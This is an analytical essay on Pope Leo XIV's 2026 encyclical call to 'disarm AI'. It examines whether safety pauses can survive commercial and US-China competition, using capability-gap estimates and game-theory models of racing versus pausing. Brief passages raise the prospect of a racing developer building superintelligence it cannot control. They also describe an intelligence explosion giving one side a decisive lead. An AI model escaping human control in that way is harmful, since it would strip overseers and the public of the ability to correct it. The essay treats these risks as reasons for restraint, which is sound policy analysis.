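# Disarming AI: Can Safety Pauses Survive Competition Between Companies and States?

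## What does it mean to disarm AI?

Pope Leo XIV uses the phrase "disarming AI" to mean freeing artificial intelligence (AI) from competition for military, commercial or cognitive dominance, without rejecting the technology. The phrase comes from *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his letter on AI and human dignity, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and presented at the Vatican on 25 May. This is difficult in practice because AI companies compete with one another, as do the United States and China, and whoever slows down for safety appears to give the lead to a rival that does not.

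The letter is an encyclical, which Maryann Cusimano Love describes in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) as one of the highest forms of teaching in the Roman Catholic Church. She notes that Leo addressed this one to everybody, not only the world's 1.4 billion Catholics. No company or state has a legal duty to obey it. The pope signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of factory workers, and he compares the arrival of AI with the industrial upheaval of that time.

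### The definition in paragraph 110

Leo XIV writes that to disarm AI is to free it from the mentality of "armed" competition (the quotation marks are his). He adds that this competition is no longer only military but also "an economic and cognitive phenomenon." Armed forces want better weapons, and companies want customers and profits. Leo does not define the cognitive part, but judging by the surrounding paragraphs, he means a contest over what people know and believe. He warns there that small groups can use AI to shape information and influence democratic processes, and that those who control AI may impose their own moral vision through it.

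Leo says the competitors race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", meaning better procedures by which AI systems learn and more material to learn from. He calls the race "armed" because of its motive, which he takes to be the desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. Defining it by motive is natural for a moral teacher, but it makes the definition hard to apply. Two companies might train the same system with the same precautions, one to cure diseases and the other to crush its competitors, and only the second would be taking part in an armed competition. Inspectors could count each company's computers, but they would have no way to inspect its motive.

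In the next clause, Leo says that disarming AI includes discrediting the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern". Earlier in the encyclical he observes that private companies, often with more resources than many governments, control the platforms, data and computing power of the digital world, and so decide who has access to it and on what terms. His criticism extends to well-meaning developers. Researchers use the word "alignment" for the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and Leo replies in paragraph 107 that giving the machines better morals will not suffice "if that morality is determined by a few". Safety-minded developers often argue that careful companies should stay ahead so that careless ones do not set the terms. Leo does not discuss this argument, but a company that acts on it is still racing, and if technical power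 gives no right to govern, using that power carefully does not give one either.

Leo also wants AI free of monopolistic control and open to debate among many cultures, and he suggests elsewhere that societies manage data as a shared good. He does not address the possibility that a remedy for monopoly could worsen racing, or the reverse. If ten companies could train the strongest systems instead of the current three, each would have more rivals to outrun, and any agreement to slow down would need more signatures. A podcast discussion by DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026), *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, presents the encyclical as opposed to centralised power and not to technology. That reading fits the clause on monopoly very well but the clause on racing less well, because a race can be thoroughly decentralised.

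The paragraph ends with the claim that "merely regulating" AI is insufficient. Leo supports regulation, and four paragraphs earlier he asks for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight, but he seems to think that rules of conduct would not end the competition itself. In his address at the launch, which the Holy See published in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he said that he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences, and he compared the task with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. The comparison is loose, because nuclear disarmament means getting rid of warheads, whereas Leo wants AI, "like nuclear energy", to serve everyone. He added that disarming is "not enough" and that we must also build.

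### Did Leo call for a pause?

Winfield writes for the Associated Press, in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, that Pope Leo called in his encyclical for a slowdown of AI. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, credits him with talking about a pause long before AI companies began to argue about one in September 2026. The Pope's own wording is more cautious than either description.

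In paragraph 106 Leo XIV defends prudence, rigorous evaluation and "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", and denies that this means opposing progress. He argues that the technology grows quickly while public awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions develop slowly, and he fears that in the meantime whoever controls the data and the computing power will write the rules. In paragraph 98 he gives another reason for care, which is that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, so even the designers have only a limited understanding of how the systems work.

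The word "adopting" matters because hospitals, schools and ministries adopt AI, while laboratories develop it. A health service could take five years to start using an AI system with patients, and its developer could train several successors in that time. Slower adoption would protect patients from a bad product, but it would do very little about a danger that arises inside the laboratory. It would slow the developer only indirectly, by reducing its revenue.

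Paragraph 107 goes beyond adoption. Leo asks there for a more active politics, "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. This makes political institutions, rather than users, responsible for slowing down. But he sets out no mechanism for a pause. He does not say which institutions would act, what event would trigger the slowdown, how long it would last, or how one country would know that another had slowed as well. The omission is understandable, since he said at the launch that the Church does not possess technical answers, but a pause among rivals would depend on these details.

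Leo came closest to the subject on 28 September 2026, on the flight home from a visit to France. US President Donald Trump had called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax", and reporters asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. He answered that the experts' concerns were not "fake news", as Winfield reports, and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026) gives a fuller account of his answer, the rest of which was measured. Leo said that he was not in panic mode and slept at night, and he did not name either country. He remarked that the head of the chip company Nvidia claimed to have found a way to put guardrails into AI while also rejecting government regulation.

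Leo proposed that political leaders, the heads of AI companies and social organisations meet, and he mentioned that the Vatican had set up its own commission on AI. Neither reporter quotes him as asking anyone to stop training AI systems. But he said the purpose of the talks was to ensure that AI "does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity", which goes further than the encyclical's language on pace. A supporter of a pause could fairly infer that somebody must be able to stop AI development before that point, though Leo did not say so.

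### The narrower call to ban autonomous weapons

Leo also uses "disarm" in something much closer to its ordinary sense. In May 2026, speaking to journalists outside Castel Gandolfo about the use of AI in recent wars, he called for a "disarmed artificial intelligence", according to Crux's *Pope Leo speaks about the use of AI in war* (2026). Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (2026) reports that Leo used the word again on 30 October, when he urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack human targets without a person deciding to strike.

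This demand predates the encyclical. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) describes it as one of a series of Church appeals, including a warning from Pope Francis in 2024. In paragraphs 197 to 200 of the encyclical, Leo asks that people remain responsible for any decision to use lethal force, that investigators be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision, and that states agree on an international framework to curb the technological arms race. Others would reserve the word "disarm" for this military use. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training and humanitarian worker, argues that the word should be taken literally when applied to autonomous weapons. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) calls for a binding treaty that prohibits those designed to target people and strictly limits the rest.

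Disarming AI in one sense would not disarm it in the other. If states banned every autonomous weapon tomorrow, the companies that train general-purpose AI would go on competing just as before, and a year without any new and more capable AI would leave existing weapons in the field. A weapons ban forbids a specific act, so governments can negotiate over the text, whereas the wider call is for people to give up an attitude.

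One sentence in the October remarks bears on both. Leo said that a reliable system that serves people "is of greater value" than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This ranks safety above capability, and it would count against training a very powerful system too early even if no army ever used it. He also asked for international institutions with independent oversight that could examine and challenge decisions about the development of AI as well as its use. That is more than he had said about development in paragraph 106, but it falls short of calling for a pause.

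### First responses, and what a moral appeal can do

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke by invitation at the encyclical's launch. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every company at the front of AI research, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to earn enough to survive, the need to keep up with the best research, the rivalry between states, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He said that good intentions do not remove these influences, so he asked for critics outside the companies whom the incentives cannot sway. Olah did not offer to slow down, and Catholic Times' *Anthropic's Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation* remarked on the gap between the industry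 he described and the conduct Leo asked for.

The US government's first reactions were mixed. The morning after the launch, a Fox Business host asked Interior Secretary Doug Burgum why the Pope was commenting on AI. According to Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for 'Editorializing' About AI*, Burgum replied that he had not known "tech editorializing" was part of the job, then moved on to electricity prices and the need for enough power to "get this stuff built". He did not dispute anything in the encyclical. Vice President J.D. Vance, a Catholic who once worked in Silicon Valley, had read only bits and pieces of it but told reporters that it sounded "very profound", according to the Weirton Daily Times' *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses, Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026).

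Burgum's answer shows how easily an official can set a moral appeal aside. An encyclical does not change what a company gains by releasing a better product first, or what a government fears from a rival with better AI. Of the pressures Olah lists, a moral appeal can directly affect only pride and ambition, because these lie in the people who make the decisions. Commercial and geopolitical pressure come from what other people do, so a developer who is persuaded by the Pope will still feel them just as strongly. Such an appeal may even make matters worse if only the conscientious slow down.

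It might matter more indirectly. Voters who share Leo's unease can press for laws that change what a company gains by hurrying. Employees can refuse some kinds of work, and the public can stop accepting "we had to, or they would have" as an excuse. All of this takes time and depends on reaching the strongest competitors. Leo XIV recognizes this problem in the case of nuclear weapons. In paragraph 194, he praises the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which over seventy countries support, but concedes that it "risks remaining largely symbolic" because the major nuclear powers have not agreed to it.

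### What slowing down can mean

People who argue about slowing AI often use a few terms loosely. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A *model* is the trained system, and *training* is the long computation in which it learns from data. *Compute* is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run models. Leo is referring to compute when he complains that computing power lies in a few hands.

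*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, which then do the same. If the cycle ran quickly, people might have little time to check one generation before the next arrived, and a small lead over a rival might become a large one. This possibility strengthens both the case for slowing down and the temptation to race. Silverman reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence".

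A *safety pause* temporarily stops training or research on more capable models in order to reduce risk. *Pacing* lets capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The slowdown that Anthropic and other companies called for in September was pacing, although headline writers often called it a pause. A *moratorium* is an agreed or imposed ban on some kind of development that lasts until stated conditions are met. The ban on autonomous weapons that Leo supports is not a moratorium, since no condition would end it.

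Pauses also differ in what they require of others. In a *unilateral* pause, one company or country stops regardless of what the rest do. In a *conditional* pause, it stops, or stays stopped, only if others do the same. A conditional pledge requires nothing until the others act, so it is easy to make but may never take effect. For example, three companies could each promise to stop if the other two do, and all keep training while they wait. A *coordinated* pause is meant to avoid this problem by having the parties agree on terms beforehand and stop together.

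A company that announces a six-month pause may mean only that it will delay a release. The new model would already exist, and the company's staff could use it during the pause, perhaps to help design the next one. The delay would give the public some protection, but the company need not fall behind.

If companies stop training, no larger model is built during the six months, but researchers can still look for better algorithms, prepare data and run small experiments, so the first training run after the pause may bring a large jump in capability. Stopping research would prevent that jump, but it is the most drastic of these steps and the hardest to define. Many experiments in controlling a model also help a company make it more useful. A company that stopped all research would lose some of the safety work it had paused to do.

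## Are companies and states really in an AI race?

Leo XIV and most people who argue over a pause assume that AI companies and governments are racing. Some of the evidence is easy to collect, because companies and governments publish much of what they spend and what they want. The consequences of coming second are harder to establish, and the case for putting speed ahead of safety depends on them.

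### Money, chips and official aims

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), drawing on a securities filing, puts the company's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Unless the payments stretch over decades, Anthropic must grow very fast to meet them, and it will not grow if customers find a better model elsewhere.

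The rest of the industry is buying computing power quickly too. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chinese developers work on a much smaller scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports that Z.ai, one of the strongest, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than Z.ai's revenue for that whole year.

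Companies in any growing industry invest, so none of this amounts to a race by itself. *Race dynamics* refers more narrowly to the pressure on each developer or state to go faster, or to take more risk, because others might. American officials have endorsed that reasoning. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as arguing that the country must accept "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is the greater risk. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, the White House declared that the United States was racing for "global dominance" and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compared the contest with the space race and proposed to remove regulations that held American companies back.

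Chinese officials use milder language, at least in front of foreigners. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set a goal of reaching a world-leading level by 2030. But at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China said it hoped AI would strengthen every industry, reflect values shared by all humanity, and help poorer countries close the digital divide. This summary comes from a Chinese magazine's introduction to an American security report, reprinted by Huxiu as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Conference slogans are weak evidence of what a government will do. By contrast, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report on Chinese AI, describes the release of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

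*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to "fast follow" by catching up in chips, borrowing what others discover, and excelling at putting AI to use in factories and infrastructure. If that is right, the two countries have somewhat different goals, and a US government that rushes to build the most capable model is partly competing with its own companies. The two countries are still competing with each other, however. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both kept developing more powerful models even as they voiced concern about the risks.

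### The cognitive contest

Competition over the use of AI gives a concrete meaning to Leo's word "cognitive". A student may ask an AI tutor about a disputed border, an official may use a model to summarise objections to a new dam, and a chemist may use one to suggest the next experiment. All of them depend on someone else's choices about what the model learned, what it refuses to discuss and which considerations it lists first. A company or country that supplies such systems to half the world influences what people believe and investigate, even if its models' answers contain no falsehoods.

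Americans have begun to worry about depending on Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee found that businesses across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models, that much of this use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. It compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid to remove. Vice President Vance warned that if America paused for safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

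The magazine introduction on Huxiu expresses the same fear from the Chinese side. It says the world runs on American operating systems, payment networks and software, which Washington can use as weapons, as it did against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. It adds that Chinese AI could help break this monopoly.

A downloaded model gives its maker less power than this suggests, because the maker cannot switch it off and a user with enough skill can retrain it. But users who want the next version will have to go back to the maker, and the committee says Chinese developers have begun to charge.

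### No finish line

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI race has no finish like the Moon landing, because a country that pulls ahead in military AI has an advantage only until the other catches up. To win permanently, it would have to use that advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation, aims that politicians who talk about winning rarely state.

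Their second objection is that knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet, but competitors could see that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which researchers call *distillation*. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

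Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. The United States has led in stealth aircraft for decades, and there is a similar lead in the machines that print the finest chips, because factories and practical know-how are hard to copy. AI depends on ideas about training, which spread easily, and on data centres, which do not. Epoch AI calculates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than two leading Chinese developers combined. Those developers still stay within months of the frontier, which is good evidence that ideas leak and that the developers are ingenious. It also means that compute is the part of the American lead most likely to last.

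The race story is also useful to the people who tell it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, reports that opponents of regulation cited an arms race with China to argue against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters also justified by the race with China, but it never became law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he says it rests on: that speed secures a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

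Abiri's case against the second assumption works better for ordinary regulation than for a pause. A duty to test a model before release may delay it by a few weeks, and clear rules can save companies time by removing uncertainty. A pause, however, delays companies by design. An argument can also be true even if a company profits from it. The companies' interests have also diverged. As the AI Now Institute notes, American limits on chip exports hurt Nvidia, and by September 2026 several leading AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown.

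### Could a lead be decisive?

The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that recursive self-improvement could create a finish line. A company whose AI became as good as its human researchers could run many thousands of copies to search for better algorithms. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could also improve chips and their manufacture, while success attracts more investment. In such an "intelligence explosion", the leader might advance too fast for rivals to catch up through leaks. Their paper cites analysts who fear that the leader could then neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missiles, or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

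There are several reasons to doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough. Arbel and Tokson point to diminishing returns and to physical limits, such as chip production and electricity, that software cannot quickly remove. Factories would still have to build any new weapon, however good its design.

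Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could give one country a decisive lead, but unlike the White House, they see this as a reason not to race. A government that believed its rival was about to gain such a lead might attack first. A government that cut corners to reach superintelligence might build something it could not control, in which case no country would have won. I think this is the most damaging point against racing, because it applies only if the advantage is as large as supporters of racing say. Rushing gains little unless AI can produce a decisive lead, and in that case the winner has to control a system far beyond its experience.

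### How long are the leads now?

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 *benchmarks*, or standard tests, then looked for an American model with the same ability as DeepSeek V4. The match was roughly OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

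DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the private results deserve more weight. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

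Later estimates of the lag are a little shorter. In July, three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, CAISI completed its assessment and found the model similar overall to a six-month-old OpenAI model. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, it puts the best open-weight models four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. Either the frontier moved faster than its trend in 2026, or the uneven timing of releases distorts the four-month estimate. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends comparing smooth trend lines, because matching a model to the nearest older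 rival can overstate or understate the lag.

Some widely quoted figures measure the gap between American and Chinese models in scores rather than time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a lead of about 3% in October. An old model and a new one can score within a few points of each other if the test is easy enough for both.

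The gap also varies by field. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, Britain's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap is wider on longer tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the overall gap could reach nine months.

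American companies are closer to one another. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading model between 18 November and 11 December 2025, and Epoch AI's index scored the models at 154, 150 and 152, with overlapping margins of error. The four-point spread equals three or four months of progress at the recent trend. More recent results depend heavily on the task. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 completed 41% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, against about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also completed about 21%, so a single release can open a large gap.

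In late 2026, the top American companies are therefore probably zero to four months apart, in an order that keeps changing. The best American and Chinese models are probably four to nine months apart. Both estimates cover only public models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful models internally, so the gaps between laboratories may be larger.

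A seven-month pause would not necessarily erase a seven-month lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own talent, data and chips from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to take from those sources, but nobody has a reliable measure of how much that would slow them.

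### Why a month may be worth more later

A one-month lead matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of the tasks an AI can complete doubles every D months, a developer m months ahead has AI that can complete tasks 2^(m/D) times as long as its rival's AI can. With a lead of seven months, the ratio is about 1.5 if the doubling takes a year, about 3.4 if it takes four months, and 128 if it takes one month.

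Under steady exponential growth, a follower seven months behind stays seven months behind, and the ratio between leader and follower doesn't change. This qualifies Arbel and Tokson's claim that self-improvement would give a durable advantage if growth were exponential. For the ratio to widen while the lag stays the same, the doubling time has to shrink, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

The evidence on whether this has begun is mixed. The straight line in Epoch AI's index suggests a constant pace. But the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the errors OpenAI's base models make in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If useful abilities also improve faster, the same delay could set a developer back much further in 2027 than it would have in 2024.

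### Incentives and self-fulfilling beliefs

Changing how people talk about an AI race would not remove the incentives to compete. Even if everyone in Washington and Beijing stopped believing in a race, Anthropic and OpenAI would still need customers, those customers would still compare models every few months, and armies would still want better software than their opponents have.

The belief that a rival state is sprinting for dominance is less well founded. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each government invests to protect itself, the other takes the investment as a threat and responds, and the response seems to confirm the original fear. Paul Triolo makes a similar argument in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, and warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips come from,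 if it thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, whether or not they were. There is little evidence that China is dashing for superintelligence now, but an American dash would give it a reason to start.

Nobody knows yet whether a lead in AI could be decisive. The answer depends on the technology, whatever governments believe, but they have to act on guesses, and fear can easily influence those guesses.

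Beliefs can also create lasting incentives. Anthropic based its $895 billion of commitments on a forecast of how much computing power it would need to keep up and how much customers would pay. The company now owes that money under contract, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

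## Why does a safety pause look like a concession to a rival?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, answer this kind of objection with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They accept that pausing alone may help the rival, but find that whether it can still be the better choice depends mostly on how dangerous the race is.

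### One choice at three levels of risk

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, simultaneously make a single choice between Pause and Race. Without a disaster, a developer that races alone gets 100 and the other gets 10, while each gets 50 if both make the same choice. A disaster leaves both with 0, even if only one raced. The probability of disaster is zero if both pause, p1 if one races and p2 if both race. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured their equivalents for AI.

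Suppose p1 is 20% and p2 is 30%. If Birch pauses, Alder can expect 80 from racing (an 80% chance of 100) and 50 from pausing. If Birch races, Alder can expect 35 from racing and 8 from pausing. Racing is better either way, and Birch faces the same payoffs, so both race and each can expect 35, although each would have had 50 if both had paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its only *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own, is for both to race.

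Now suppose p1 is 60% and p2 is 70%. Alder does better by pausing if Birch pauses (50 against 40) and by racing if Birch races (15 against 4). Each wants to match the other, so there are two equilibria, and both prefer the one in which they pause. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

Finally, if p1 stays at 60% and p2 rises to 95%, a second racer makes disaster almost certain. Alder should then pause even if Birch is racing, because pausing yields 4, compared with 2.5 for racing.

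| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Alder's payoff if Birch pauses | Alder's payoff if Birch races | Alder's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | Race 80, Pause 50 | Race 35, Pause 8 | Race |
| 60% | 70% | Race 40, Pause 50 | Race 15, Pause 4 | Match Birch |
| 60% | 95% | Race 40, Pause 50 | Race 2.5, Pause 4 | Pause |

Alder's pause helps Birch in every row. Even in the last row, where pausing is clearly right, it raises Alder's expected payoff from 2.5 to 4 and Birch's from 2.5 to 40. A government that cares mainly about its position relative to a rival might refuse to pause because the rival would end up 36 ahead, even though refusing lowers its own expected payoff. So even if a pause would help China, that doesn't settle whether the United States should pause.

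In the assurance game, Alder also has to guess what Birch will do. With the figures in the second row, Alder does better by pausing if it thinks Birch is at least 52% likely to pause. If p1 were 51% instead of 60%, a lone racer could expect 49, just below the 50 from a joint pause, and Alder would need to be 91% sure that Birch would pause. Two developers who want to pause can end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

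### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far Alder and Birch have agreed about the risks. Suppose instead that Alder puts p1 at 60% and Birch puts it at 20%, because Birch thinks a developer with nobody close behind would have time to be careful. They still agree that a race between them would have a 70% chance of ending in disaster. Alder then wants to match Birch's choice, while Birch prefers to race whatever Alder does.

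Alder pauses and hopes that Birch will follow. By Birch's figures, Alder has turned down an expected 80 for at most 50, which looks absurd as a safety measure. Birch may conclude that Alder is working in secret, or has fallen behind and wants everyone to wait. Birch keeps racing. By Alder's figures, Birch has given up a certain 50 for an expected 40, so Alder infers that Birch either badly wants to dominate or thinks the pause is fake. Alder goes back to racing, because racing gives it 15 and pausing gives it 4, and Birch takes this as proof that the pause was never serious.

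Inspecting Alder's data centres would show Birch that the pause was real, and probably that Alder was sincerely afraid, but Birch would still expect 80 from racing. To change Birch's choice, someone would have to persuade it that p1 is above 50%, or change the payoffs, for example with a penalty for racing.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives five conditions for diagnosing failures of this kind:

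1. Several independent actors make their own decisions.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Something obstructs enforcement, such as the lack of a common authority, or promises that nobody can check.

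Dasdan proves that the third and fourth conditions together make universal racing the only equilibrium of a game played once, and that this equilibrium is bad for everybody. Identical players reach this outcome only if both conditions hold, but players who differ can reach it without both. Alder and Birch, for example, both race even though racing is dominant only for Birch, because Alder's best reply to a racer is to race.

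If the players meet repeatedly, the threat of a permanent return to racing can sometimes keep a joint pause going. In the first row of the table, cheating once gains 30, while each later round of joint pausing is worth 15 more than a round of racing. By Dasdan's formula the pause holds if both developers value the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If each detects only half of the other's cheating, the figure rises to four-fifths. But the threat is empty if the first cheat wins the race outright, because there is no later round in which to punish it. (Rivals who can adjust their speed as they go have more options than this.)

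Dasdan argues, but does not derive, that AI meets the third and fourth conditions. The argument for the third is that a developer that falls behind may lose its market for good. One argument for the fourth is that even the likely winner should prefer restraint, since technological leads may be temporary. These two arguments are in tension, because a temporary lead is a weaker reason to race. Dasdan concedes that the problem may be one of assurance.

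### An early model, and why knowledge can be dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* as a competition between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

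A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) is at least 1. Adding teams lowers s because a team's skimping on safety adds danger only if that team wins, which happens less often with more teams. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2.

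| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities does harm here because a team can see when cutting corners would change who wins. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. At full enmity, which has a value of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team would benefit from dropping its own precautions to overtake it.

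Neither finding always holds. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals who know more about each other may also discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less.

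The leading American companies are in the more dangerous position because public test scores show each of them how close the others are. The harmful knowledge in this model is about a rival's capability, not about whether it has paused. In an assurance game, a cautious developer most needs to know whether a rival has actually paused, but an inspection to confirm this might also reveal how close the rival is.

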